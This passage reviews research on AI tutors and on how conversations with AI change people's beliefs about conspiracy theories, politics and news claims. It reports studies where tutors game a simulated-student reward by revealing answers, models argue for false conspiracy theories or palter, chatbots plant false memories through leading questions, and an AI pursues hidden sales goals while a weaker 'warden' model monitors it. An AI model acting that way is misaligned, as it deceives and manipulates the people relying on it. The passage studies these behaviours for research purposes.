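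A bigger problem with the simulated child is that the model playing it already contains the science the child is meant to discover, so it can produce the word "photosynthesis" with very little help. The same model that rated depth during training also judged whether the child had reached the idea, which could favour tutors that had learned to score well with that model.

*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) addresses one way a tutor can exploit its reward. If the reward depends on whether a simulated student solves the problem they are discussing, the tutor can raise it most easily by stating the solution. The paper instead tests the student on a new version of the problem and hides the tutor's messages, so the student sees only what it wrote itself. This resembles a test of unassisted transfer, except that the student is a model. The tutor must also pass two yes-or-no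 checks, one for factual accuracy and one for not giving away the solution, which replace a graded penalty. The new test alone did not stop tutors from telling students the answer, but the checks made this less common.

Training a model to teach well may also have a drawback for people who want to evaluate claims. Adak and colleagues cite evidence that training on tutoring dialogues can make a model less factual and worse at reasoning. A model with those faults would be more likely to ask about the wrong premise.

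### How ordinary assistants respond to errors

Many people who discuss a claim with an AI use a general assistant that hasn't been set up as a tutor. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examines how seven such models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, respond when a user mentions something false in passing. In each prompt, a student asking for search terms or a professor asking for academic papers included a false statement about the subject. Across five languages, the models objected in 65.3% of their replies. They objected less often when the user attributed the statement to a textbook than to a friend.

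Many objections were easy to miss. Typically, fewer than half of the replies that objected said outright that the statement was wrong. Others used phrases such as "increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". In 29.4% of all replies, the model mixed an objection with praise or agreement, often putting the objection second. The replies averaged about 47 lines, of which two or three contained the objection.

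The researchers then had 300 people rate the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's reply. Among English and German speakers, only explicit correction reliably lowered the ratings. Even after explicit correction, English speakers called the statement inaccurate only 46.7% of the time, compared with 28.7% after an indirect objection. Chinese speakers' ratings fell significantly only when the reply combined agreement with an indirect objection, so directness may not work equally well in every language. Participants saw only false statements, so some may just have become more doubtful in general.

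A guiding question is another indirect way to object. The experiment didn't test questions, but it suggests that someone could read "What is the source for that?" in a long reply and not realise that the AI has found an error. Such a question is more likely to work if it stands alone.

The models often recognised the same statements as false when the user asked directly whether they were true. Starting the reply with "Wait a minute" made most models object more often, though some of the extra objections were to true statements. This suggests that part of the problem is how the models choose what to say, rather than a lack of knowledge.

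### Commercial study modes

In 2025, three large AI companies added settings that make their assistants teach through questions. Anthropic was first, in April. According to its *Introducing Claude for Education* (2025), Claude's Learning mode guides students' reasoning instead of providing answers. Like LFTutor, it may ask for evidence, with questions such as "What evidence supports your conclusion?"

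OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes a mode that combines Socratic questions, hints, prompts for self-reflection and quizzes. Study mode runs on instructions that OpenAI wrote with teachers and other experts, not on a specially trained model. OpenAI chose this approach because it could revise the instructions quickly, and accepted "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations" as a result. It planned to train the behaviour into its main models later. Users can turn study mode off during a conversation, so a student who gets tired of questions can ask for the answer.

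Google, by contrast, concluded that better prompting alone was not enough to make a useful learning tool (Heymans, 2025, *Guided Learning in Gemini*). It therefore trained a family of models called LearnLM for teaching and built their abilities into Gemini.

These are the companies' own descriptions, and none of the three announcements reports a test of whether students learned more. Google's *Learn in newer, deeper ways with Gemini* does report that educators and teaching experts preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro to rival models. Experts can recognise good teaching technique, but their preferences don't show what a student will remember. The modes are also meant for coursework, not for judging doubtful claims.

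### Model judges and simulated learners

Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues reviewed, 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, but only 34 measured any result for the learner or the task. Just nine linked an estimate of what the learner knows to the choice of the tutor's next move, and then to a measured result. Fourteen used simulated students, which are inexpensive and can repeat the same conversation with many tutors. However, a tutor that does well with simulated students may do badly with people.

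A capable model has difficulty acting like someone who knows less, and *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) cites the term "competence paradox" for this problem. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the resulting errors can be superficial slips instead of stable misconceptions. If a simulated student gives up a false belief as soon as the tutor asks any question, every question will look effective. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) therefore tests whether simulated misconceptions stay stable during a conversation.

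Simulated students also behave unlike real ones. *StudentSim* (2026) summarises earlier research in which teachers found them too attentive, emotionally flat and too sophisticated in their language. In Shi and colleagues' study, simulated students built tidy arguments and rarely attacked what the tutor said, while human participants offered counterexamples, contradicted themselves and made emotional appeals such as "You don't care about my opinion". The basic tutor also repeated itself less with people than with simulated students, so the 60% repetition rate in the pilot study is probably higher than it would be in practice.

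Better simulators may reduce these problems. *StudentSim* trains each simulated student on a real student's records. *PEARL* (2026), another method for training Socratic tutors, separates what the simulated student knows from how it talks. Researchers still have to compare the simulations with real students before relying on them.

Experiments with real learners are becoming more common. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Stanford AI Hub for Education, 2026) counted 52 papers with causal evidence on AI in education, up from 20 eight months earlier. Their results can be hard to predict. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes two studies of AI tutors that involved the same researcher. One found tentative signs that a little practice with AI might help struggling middle-school pupils with maths, while the other found that an AI assistant lowered university students' grades.

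A similar experiment with LFTutor would be fairly simple. Researchers could randomly assign people to debate with LFTutor, debate with the basic tutor or read a short explanation of the same fallacies. Everyone would then judge new passages, half fallacious and half sound, without help. The sound passages would show whether LFTutor's refusal to concede teaches people to tell fallacious arguments from sound ones or to find fault with both.

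## Belief change in AI dialogue and the risk of leading questions

The people who debated with LFTutor defended passages that its designers had chosen for them. In other experiments, people discuss their own beliefs with an AI, and researchers measure whether they change their minds. People may change their minds because they learned of good evidence and responded to it sensibly. But a persuasive AI can also talk them into false beliefs, and they may not notice the difference.

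### Dialogues about conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) suggests that conspiracy believers rarely see evidence that answers their own reasons for believing. Psychologists have often assumed instead that facts do little to change believers' minds, because the theories satisfy a need for certainty or control.

American participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each theory into a short statement, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how sure they were that it was true. The model then received each participant's reasons and rating, with instructions to persuade them out of the belief. After a three-round conversation lasting about eight minutes, participants rated the statement again. A control group talked to the AI about something unrelated.

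Belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first, 27% of people who had discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Their ratings had not changed significantly when the researchers asked again ten days and two months later.

In 2026 the journal *Science* warned readers about errors in the study, which it had published. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the published analysis did not match the article's screening rules, and the public dataset contained stray rows from a coding error. Costello and colleagues released corrected data that September. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and belief still fell by about 20%, although the exact figures in points may differ from those above. Retraction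 Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and found one misleading and none false. According to the published article, the AI also did not reduce belief in conspiracy theories that are true. So people's beliefs became more accurate because the AI gave them mostly sound evidence. That doesn't mean they became better at judging claims for themselves, which the next section discusses.

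### Which part of the dialogue changed people's minds

In a follow-up with 2,193 people, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed one feature of the dialogue at a time.

| Experiment | What the AI did | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First | Standard dialogue | 10.9 |
| First | Tried to inform instead of persuade | 11.6 |
| First | Gave replies about half as long | 13.8 |
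| First | Held the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| First | Standard dialogue, after a warning that it would try to change people's minds | 9.1 |
| First | Tried to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| Second | Standard dialogue | 14.6 |
| Second | Sent one tailored message | 11.8 |
| Second | Discussed an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

Only removing the evidence and reasoning made a clear difference. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points, so the other features may still have contributed. An earlier abstract of *Just the facts* called the result when the AI gave no evidence "a null effect". The newer version estimates the fall in belief at between 1.4 and 6.3 points, which excludes zero. But the low end of that range is no larger than the fall among people in the second experiment who had talked about subjects such as cats and dogs.

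People also didn't seem to be simply deferring to the AI. Those who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but even among people with low trust, belief fell by nearly 11 points more than in the control groups. People whose ratings had fallen mostly said they were persuaded by facts and logic.

These results do not show that questioning is ineffective, because the AI that withheld evidence wasn't questioning people in the Socratic sense. It told them the theory was false, used stories and analogies, and in 91% of its opening messages asked them to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. The results do suggest that a questioner who supplies no facts depends on what the other person already knows.

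Suppose someone thinks the moon landings were faked because the American flag seems to wave where there is no air. An AI could ask what else might hold a flag out. A thoughtful person might guess that the flag had some kind of support, but they couldn't confirm it from the question alone. If the AI then says that the flag had a horizontal rod along its top edge, the question will have prepared them to see why the rod matters.

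Other research favours specific evidence. PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* describes an analysis of many experiments, which found that examining a theory's dates, timelines and numbers worked better than encouraging general scepticism. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports a study of 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Those who discussed their theory with an AI ended up believing it less than those who read a fact sheet or talked about something else.

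### A chatbot that only asked questions

*Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* (Meyer, Enders and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test of questioning without facts. In street epistemology, the questioner asks how people arrived at a belief and how reliable that method is, without arguing against the belief. The chatbot asked people for their reasons for believing a conspiracy theory and then for their doubts about it, without introducing any facts or statistics. Other participants wrote down either their reasons or their doubts, without a chatbot.

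Belief fell significantly in all three groups, with no significant differences between them. It fell about as much in a fourth group, whose members wrote down their doubts about ordinary claims about food, such as the idea that spicy food is good for the metabolism. Meyer and colleagues conclude that reflection can weaken belief in true claims as well as false ones, at least at first. By the measures described earlier, that would be a change in response bias with no gain in discernment.

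Even the fall in belief is uncertain, because the experiment had no group that simply rated the same claim twice. For each person, the researchers picked a claim that the person had rated highly, and unusually high ratings tend to be lower the second time. This could explain why belief fell among people who listed reasons in favour of a theory, when the experiments described earlier suggest that doing so should have had no effect or made them more confident. Among people with the strongest general tendency to see conspiracies, belief did not change significantly in any group.

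### Persuading people of false theories

If evidence changes people's minds, a dishonest AI could change them with false evidence. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued for or against it. Fact-checking software rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false. The table shows how far belief moved with three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

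| Version of GPT-4o | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +14 | −12 | 26 |
| Standard | +12 | −13 | 25 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | +5 | −11 | 16 |

On average, the first two versions changed minds about as much in either direction. People rated arguments for the theories slightly higher than arguments against them, at 4.1 versus 3.8 out of 5 with the unsafeguarded version. But arguments against a theory produced more big changes, which is one sign of sensitivity to the truth. With the same version, 16% of people moved at least 40 points away from their theory, while 7% moved that far towards it. The damage was also reversible. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, people believed the theories less than they had at the start.

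Telling the AI to be accurate weakened its case for the theories but didn't eliminate the effect. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model began by collecting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. In the rest, it could still mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, a practice known as paltering.

A fourth experiment used four of the most capable models at the time. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all raised belief substantially when told to argue for a theory. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite the same instruction, and belief fell by 14 points. People who talk to an AI about a doubtful claim therefore depend heavily on whether its developer has trained it to resist such instructions.

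These experiments make it hard to treat a changed mind as evidence of good reasoning. Revising a belief is reasonable when a knowledgeable source provides relevant facts, but people revised theirs almost as readily when the facts were invented, because they couldn't check them during the conversation.

### When there is no agreed answer

Researchers can usually say which direction of belief change is an improvement when the subject is a conspiracy theory, but this is much harder with political disputes. *Beyond argumentation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, reports two experiments with 5,000 participants on contentious American policies. In a Socratic dialogue, an AI prompted people to set out arguments for their position. The analyses were preregistered, meaning the plan was recorded before the results came in.

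The first experiment compared the Socratic dialogue with reflective writing, an AI that helped people manage their emotions, and an AI that corrected their grammar. The dialogue made extreme positions on mental-health-based gun regulation significantly more moderate. The second experiment covered abortion, handgun regulation and voter ID requirements, and compared the dialogue only with grammar correction. People with extreme views again became more moderate, most of all on abortion. They also gave more to causes across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments. Because the comparison groups also contained people with extreme views, the tendency of extreme ratings to drift towards the average can't explain the result.

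After a month, some but not all of the effects remained, and there was little change on issues people hadn't discussed. The platform went into use in Washington, D.C. city proceedings in July 2025, according to The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025).

Moderation is probably an improvement when an extreme view rests on a factual belief that people hold too confidently. Suppose some people are certain that voter ID laws reduce turnout, others are certain that they don't, and a conversation leaves everyone 80% sure of their original view. The Brier score of those who were wrong improves from 1 to 0.64, while the score of those who were right worsens from 0 to 0.04. The average therefore improves as long as fewer than nine in ten of them were right. The improvement is only in calibration, since nobody has learned which side is correct.

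A dispute about values has no such score. In 1850, an American who demanded the immediate end of slavery held an extreme position, and a more moderate one would not have been better. A measure that counts any move towards the middle as progress would be wrong in this case.

The Stanford results offer some support for each interpretation. An analysis of the transcripts linked moderation to considering more alternative perspectives, which is part of reasoning well, but did not find that people's arguments had improved. The effects were concentrated among people who began with low confidence, had little contact with the other party and were easily influenced by cues from political leaders. People who seldom meet opponents may have good reason to reconsider after thinking about their views, but people who follow leaders easily may also follow an AI whose questions seem to favor moderation.

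Critics raise a related objection to the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that helps groups agree by drafting statements for people with differing views to endorse. In Communications of the ACM, they argue that maximising agreement is the wrong goal because democratic deliberation also has to explore conflict.

### Explaining how a policy works

The Stanford dialogues resemble an older method that tries to moderate people's views by exposing gaps in their understanding. People tend to overestimate how well they can explain everyday objects such as zips and toilets, a mistake called the illusion of explanatory depth. In 2013, Philip Fernbach and colleagues tested whether the same was true of policies such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. They asked people to explain, step by step, how a policy would produce its effects. Afterwards, people rated their understanding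 of the policy lower and held less extreme positions. Listing reasons for their position did not have this effect.

Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio tried to repeat the findings in three preregistered studies, published in 2021, with just over 1,000 people. Participants again reported understanding the policies less well after trying to explain them, but their positions did not become more moderate.

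The second step was always open to doubt. Someone may support cap-and-trade because economists they trust recommend it, or because they think polluters should pay. Discovering that they can't explain how the permits work does little to undermine either reason. An AI that asks for an explanation may still help people see what they need to look up.

The two lines of research also conflict. *Beyond argumentation* found moderation after an AI asked for supporting arguments, which is close to the task that made no difference in Fernbach's experiments. The AI's follow-up questions may have led people to perspectives they wouldn't have reached by writing a list. Testing this would require giving some people only the opening question.

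### How questions steer

An AI that only asks questions can still push people towards a conclusion. For example, a question can presuppose a claim, which people who answer the question tend to accept. "Why did NASA destroy the evidence of the moon landing?" presupposes that NASA destroyed evidence on purpose. NASA probably erased and reused some original tapes when it needed more, and recordings of the broadcast survive. A person who replies "to save money, perhaps" has rejected the sinister motive but still accepted that NASA deliberately destroyed the evidence.

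An AI can also be selective about which claims it questions. Most people who believe in the moon landings have never examined a moon rock or met an astronaut, so asking "How do you know that?" can make them feel they have no good reason for their belief. The same is true of most facts people learn from others. If an AI asks this question only about claims it considers false, it will lower belief in those claims without giving any specific reason to doubt them.

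The choice of topic matters even if each question is fair. A conversation about whether the Moon landings were faked that spends ten minutes on flags and shadows may never reach the 382 kilograms of rock and soil that the Apollo missions brought back for scientists to study. The person then judges the claim on the evidence they have just been thinking about.

Finally, people who reach a conclusion through their own answers may feel it is theirs, and so have less reason to be suspicious. In the Stanford experiments, people reported equal control over their thinking whether or not they had the Socratic dialogue. *Beyond argumentation* interprets this as a sign that the dialogue preserved autonomy. But successful steering could produce the same reports, since people can't report an influence they didn't notice. Meyer and colleagues likewise say their method avoids manipulation, but warn that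 someone with bad intentions could use it to weaken true beliefs.

Questions are harder to police than false statements because they often contain no claim that a fact-checker can rate. Instructing an AI to use only accurate claims, which helped with GPT-4o, would not stop it from asking one-sided questions.

### False memories and deceptive explanations

Leading questions can even change what people remember. In a 2024 experiment, Samantha Chan and colleagues showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. Some then answered questions about it, including five misleading ones. One implied that the robbers had arrived by car, although they had come on foot. One group answered the questions in a survey, while another answered the same questions in a conversation with a chatbot based on a language model, which also agreed with people's answers and elaborated on them.

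People who talked to this chatbot gave false answers to 36% of the misleading questions. That was about 1.7 times the rate among people who took the survey and more than three times the rate in a control group that got no misleading questions beforehand. A week later, they had about as many false memories as before and were still more confident in them than the control group was in its own.

The researchers had instructed the chatbot to reinforce people's answers, so the result does not show what an ordinary assistant would do. Remembering a video also differs from evaluating a claim, though people often judge claims by what they remember. Still, the result suggests that a chatbot's reply to an answer can mislead as much as its question. For example, a tutor that says "Good point" when someone accepts a false premise makes the premise harder to doubt.

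Explanations can also mislead people. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 589 people rated whether news headlines were true, and a similar number rated trivia statements. After each rating, an AI told them whether the statement was true, and they could revise their answer. The AI was wrong about half the time. For some people, it also gave a reason, written by the older model GPT-3.

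False verdicts were more persuasive when they came with a reason, and deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not reliably protected. But explanations were less convincing when their reasons did not support the conclusion, so some people did notice bad logic.

One of the paper's examples is mislabelled. The paper labels the statement that an aeroplane's black box is black as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. If the experiment used the same label, people who believed the "deceptive" explanation learned something true. This would affect the results for trivia, but not those for news headlines.

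Danry and colleagues' finding about logic suggests one reason to worry about deceptive questions, although they did not test them. Readers have a chance to spot a bad step in an explanation because the reasoning has to be stated. A question can leave that step for readers to supply, and people may be less critical of an inference they make themselves.

### Testing whether an AI steers people

To check whether an AI steers people, researchers can have it question them about both true and false claims. This also shows whether people have become more doubtful in general. If belief falls only for the false claims, people may have reasoned better, or the AI may have recognised those claims and questioned them more aggressively. Researchers can separate these explanations only if the questions are equally hard for true and false claims. They could give the AI a fixed set of questions to ask about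 every claim, or have raters who don't know which claims are true score the difficulty of each question.

Another test is to change what the AI believes at the start. Half the participants talk to an AI that has been told the claim is true, and half to one that has been told it is false. Both AIs have the same instructions to ask fair questions. The gap between the two groups' final beliefs measures how much the AI's starting belief influenced them. The experiments with GPT-4o amount to this test for open persuasion, and the standard model produced a gap of 25 points. Some gap should be expected even from a questioning AI, but a designer could compare versions and choose the one with the smallest. A small gap is not enough by itself, because both AIs could share a flaw that leads everyone to the same mistake.

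Researchers can also tell people about the AI's aim beforehand. If the effect then disappears, it probably came more from people's trust in a neutral questioner than from the content of the conversation. Costello and colleagues gave such a warning in *Just the Facts*, and it made little difference, so the effect did not depend on hiding the AI's purpose.

### A second AI that warns of manipulation

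These tests help researchers before a system goes into use, but they don't protect someone in the middle of a conversation. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) proposes a second model for that purpose. The "warden" reads the conversation as it happens and sends the user a private warning if it detects manipulation. It can't block or change the other AI's messages, and the user can ignore its warnings.

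In one experiment, 120 people each made four decisions with an AI's help: which candidate to hire, which fund to invest in, which business strategy to present to a board, and how much access to give a coding assistant. In two of the four decisions, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund that earned the broker a high fee. Half of the experimental conditions included a warden.

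The AI achieved its hidden goal 65.4% of the time without a warden model monitoring it and 30.4% of the time with one. The rate fell by 38 to 45 percentage points for three of the decisions. For hiring, it fell by 19 points, which was not statistically significant. The warden was a weaker model than the AI it monitored, which matters because the most capable systems may have no stronger model to monitor them.

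When the AI had no hidden goal, the warden also made people wary of its help, and the share who made the appropriate decision fell by 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring task, the warden often misclassified an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. Some of the drop was less serious than it sounds, since people who refused the coding assistant access to a folder often offered to share specific files instead.

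Whether a warden is worthwhile depends on how common manipulation is. If one conversation in 100 is manipulative and these rates hold, a warden would prevent about 3.5 bad decisions in every 1,000 conversations and cause about 85. It would prevent more than it caused only if more than about one conversation in five were manipulative. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful, so a warden could still be worth having where a single manipulated decision, such as giving an AI access to private files, would do great harm.

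Wachowiak and colleagues tested decisions in which the AI had something to sell or obtain, not conversations about whether a claim is true. Leading questions could be harder for a warden to spot, because each question may look reasonable on its own. The warden had trouble with hiring, which suggests it would also flag fair questions about an argument's weaknesses. A warning might be more useful if it listed what the conversation has left out, so that someone who has spent ten minutes on the flag could then ask about the rocks.

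## What remains when the AI's help is removed

An AI that guards people against false claims protects them only while it is running. People also hear doubtful claims from friends, on television and on websites they read in a hurry, where they have only their own judgement to rely on. Many designers hope that an AI that asks questions will improve that judgement. To find out whether it does, researchers have to take the AI away and test how well people evaluate claims without it.

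### Fading and the test that follows it

A tutor that fades its help, withdrawing it as the learner improves, has to decide when to give less. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* describes the usual rule, drawn from studies of human tutors, of giving more help after the learner fails and less after the learner succeeds.

Suppose a web page says that weighted blankets cure insomnia, and the page comes from an official-sounding sleep institute that is owned by a company that sells blankets. An AI could begin by looking up the owner and showing the reader what it found. On a second, similar page, it would only suggest finding out who runs the site. On a third, it would ask what the reader would check first, and on a fourth it would say nothing until the reader had reached a judgement. If the reader missed who owned a site, the AI would give more help on the next page.

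If fading has worked, the reader can check a page without AI. The proper test is therefore unassisted transfer, in which the reader evaluates new claims without AI. Otherwise, a good result may come from the AI's help or from remembering the answer about weighted blankets.

Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, also requires a delay. He asks researchers to state what else people may use during the test, because judging a claim with web search and judging it without are different abilities. He then separates two effects that are easy to confuse:

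Transfer effect = later accuracy after practising with the AI − later accuracy after some other activity

Availability effect = accuracy now with the AI − accuracy now without it

Researchers measure later accuracy without giving anyone the AI. In an invented example, people later judge 70% of new claims correctly if they practised with an AI, 70% if they practised without one, and 60% if they didn't practise. The AI's transfer effect is 10 percentage points compared with no practice and zero compared with practice without the AI. If the AI also adds 20 points whenever it is switched on, people do much better while using it but learn no more than they would by practising without it, which Trattner calls "verification on loan".

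### Why easy practice may teach less

Robert Bjork's theory of desirable difficulties predicts such results. In 1994, he argued that some conditions that make practice harder, and performance during practice worse, improve what people remember later. In a 2006 experiment, Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students read a short passage and then either read it again or try to recall it. Students who reread it remembered more after five minutes (81% compared with 75%) but less after a week (42% compared with 56%).

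A related finding is the generation effect, which Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf named in 1978. People remember a word better if they produce it themselves than if they read it, for instance if they complete "rapid–f___" instead of reading "rapid–fast".

If judging claims works the same way, people will score best while an AI finds the evidence and states the verdict for them, but poorly once that help is removed. Guiding questions should produce results somewhere in between, since the person does part of the work.

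For *From Scaffolding to Internalization*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed six first-aid instructors who teach chest compressions. One described a similar problem, saying that novices keep a steady rhythm while a metronome is running but that their rate quickly drifts once it stops. The researchers therefore built a training system that reduces its guidance in three stages. An instructor's impression is much weaker evidence than an experiment, and chest compression is a physical skill, unlike evaluating claims.

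Difficulty helps people learn only if they can overcome it. Kevin Aslett and colleagues reported in 2024 that asking people to search online about false news stories could make them more likely to believe the stories. Someone who works hard and reaches the wrong answer may remember that answer well.

### The Althea experiment

*Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of this trade-off for judging claims. The paper's chatbot, also called Althea, retrieves evidence about a claim and offers four kinds of check: who published the claim, whether professional fact-checkers have rated it, what further evidence exists, and what people argue on each side.

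The participants were 961 American adults (the abstract of an earlier version gives 642). They judged claims such as "Duolingo apologized for calling JK Rowling 'mean' in a German lesson", which is true, as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. There were four groups:

- **Guided exploration.** People chose among Althea's checks, and after each one Althea asked what they made of it.
- **Summary verdict.** Althea began with an overall judgement and the sources behind it.
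- **Self-search.** People checked the claim themselves, using any websites or tools they liked.
- **Unrelated news.** People read news articles that had nothing to do with the claim.

Ten days later, participants judged new claims without Althea. Every group except self-search also rejudged five of the original claims. Nobody had told participants in the meantime which claims were true.

| | Guided exploration | Summary verdict | Self-search | Unrelated news |
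|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct straight after the task | 83.5% | 84.0% | 73.2% | 59.1% |
| Correct on the same claims ten days later | 58.3% | 57.5% | Not tested | 49.3% |
| Correct on new claims ten days later | 58.7% | 60.8% | 77.1% | 61.4% |
| Share of participants who returned | 74.5% | 70.6% | 45.8% | 67.3% |

Both versions of Althea helped a great deal at first, but after ten days most of the benefit had gone, even for the claims people had discussed with it. By contrast, researchers found lasting changes after AI dialogues about conspiracy theories. On new claims, people who had used Althea did no better than people who had read unrelated news.

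That comparison is the most reliable part of the experiment because the researchers assigned people to these three groups at random. But it can't rule out a small effect. Each person judged only five new claims, and the published test statistics imply that guided exploration could have left people from about ten points worse than the news readers to five points better. The median practice session also lasted only 14 minutes.

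Participants picked up checking habits from guided exploration. At the follow-up, they still used more kinds of checks than people who got the summary. But the number of checks people used in the first session did not predict their accuracy ten days later. A reader can look at a source, a fact-check and both sides of an argument and still not know how to weigh them.

### Did guided exploration withhold the verdict?

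The experiment would be better evidence about questioning if guided exploration had left the verdict entirely to the participants, but Churina and colleagues are inconsistent about whether it did. They say in the introduction that this version gave no verdict, but in the discussion that people received one after reviewing the evidence.

A sample conversation shows why both descriptions are possible. The participant says that a claim from social media may not be credible, and Althea replies with its own provisional decision, "Not Enough Evidence". The participant then asks about fact-checks, and Althea reports that the fact-checking site Snopes rates the claim true. Even if Althea gave no final judgement of its own, participants who chose to ask about fact-checks saw the judgement of professional fact-checkers.

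People in the summary group could also explore further evidence, and they used an average of 3.1 kinds of check, compared with 4.0 in the guided group. This overlap may be why the two groups' results were so similar. An AI that asked questions and never revealed a rating might leave people better or worse prepared than either version of Althea did.

### Why the self-searchers did best

The self-searchers' 77.1% on new claims seems to strongly support desirable difficulties, but other explanations are possible because Churina and colleagues recruited this group later than the others instead of assigning people to it at random. Its members resembled the other participants in age, gender, education and politics, but the published results don't show that they were equally good at judging claims beforehand.

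More than half of them also failed to return for the follow-up. If the better judges were more likely to come back, the group's average would rise without anyone having learned anything. Churina and colleagues checked this in three ways:

1. They compared the first-session scores of self-searchers who returned with those of self-searchers who didn't. The averages were 75.8% and 71.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who returned had slightly more education and income.
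2. They removed the self-searchers' highest scores, enough of them to offset the group's lower return rate. The average fell to between 63% and 67%, depending on the comparison group. This was still above the other groups' scores, but no longer significantly so.
3. They worked out how badly the missing self-searchers would have had to do to cancel the advantage. The answer was an average of 43% to 48%.

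The third check showed that the people who dropped out had scored 71% in the first session, so dropout alone probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Churina and colleagues also measure change inconsistently. They report that the self-searchers gained 10.2 points relative to the news readers between the two sessions, but this figure uses new claims for the self-searchers and repeated claims for the news readers, who did much worse on the repeated ones. On the new claims, the news readers who returned rose from 58.2% to 61.4% and the self-searchers rose from 75.8% to 77.1%, so the self-searchers kept their lead but did not increase it.

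The self-searchers could have gained that lead in the first session by looking things up, but it is unclear whether they could also do so in the second. Churina and colleagues write that the self-searchers judged the new claims with no tool, but also that their practice and test conditions matched. During practice, they could use the whole web, and possibly other chatbots. If some of them kept searching, that would be enough to explain their steady lead.

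The generation effect also fits this result less well than Churina and colleagues suggest. It predicts that people will remember conclusions they worked out for themselves, but the self-searchers never judged their original claims again. To do well on new claims, they had to learn how to check claims, not just remember answers.

Practising alone was also unpopular. On the recruitment platform, participants rated the self-searchers' second session 3.5 out of 5, while other sessions got at least 4.4. A teacher can require students to practise anyway, but most chatbot users can stop whenever they want.

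A study by Trattner and his collaborators avoids some of these problems. They randomly assigned 552 American adults to one of three ways of practising on ten health claims. One group saw the AI's answer first. Another saw the evidence and had to judge each claim before the AI answered. The third practised with sources. After about eight days, 474 of them returned to judge 16 new claims with evidence but no AI answer.

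Making people judge first did not improve their later accuracy, even though the extra effort should have helped them learn more. Their odds of being right were about 21% lower than for people who saw the AI's answer first, with an uncertainty range from 38% lower to no difference. This suggests that a pause before the answer is not enough to teach people how to check claims. The AI was always right, so the study doesn't show what people learn from an AI that makes mistakes.

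### A month of persuasive dialogues

People might learn more from repeated sessions. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) held sessions at the start of a month-long study, after two weeks and after four weeks. Of the 105 people they recruited, 67 completed all three sessions and passed the attention checks.

In each session, people judged whether four news pictures with headlines were real or AI-generated. They then discussed each one with an AI for up to nine rounds and judged it again. Finally, they judged new items without help.

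This AI persuaded people instead of leaving them to work out the answer. It tried to change their minds when they were wrong and reinforced their views when they were right, using instructions the researchers had adapted from the dialogues about conspiracy theories. The researchers had removed in advance the six items the AI got wrong, so a participant who always agreed with it would have scored 100%.

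People's accuracy rose by an average of 21.3 percentage points while they used the AI. Their accuracy on new items judged straight after using it was 15.3 points lower in the fourth week than in the first session. Nearly all of the fall came from people accepting more fakes as real, while their accuracy on real items hardly changed. By the measures described earlier, this is a loss of discernment, because a general shift towards trusting everything would also have raised accuracy on real items.

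But people made these judgements at the end of a 40-minute session, when they may have been tired or still expecting the AI to do the checking. Their judgements at the start of each session are a better test of lasting skill, because about two weeks had passed since they last used the AI. Scores on those judgements fell by 6.8 points over the month, but the plausible range runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so the fall could be due to chance.

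Rani and colleagues had no comparison group without the AI. People who judged the same items on their own for a month might also have become less accurate, because they got bored or because the later items happened to be harder. The study gives good reason to doubt that the dialogues taught people much, but it can't show that the dialogues damaged anyone's ability.

Many participants still felt they had learned. The researchers classed 18 of the 67 as "progressive learners", who began sceptical of the AI and later credited it with teaching them. One said the AI had taught them to compare many credible sources.

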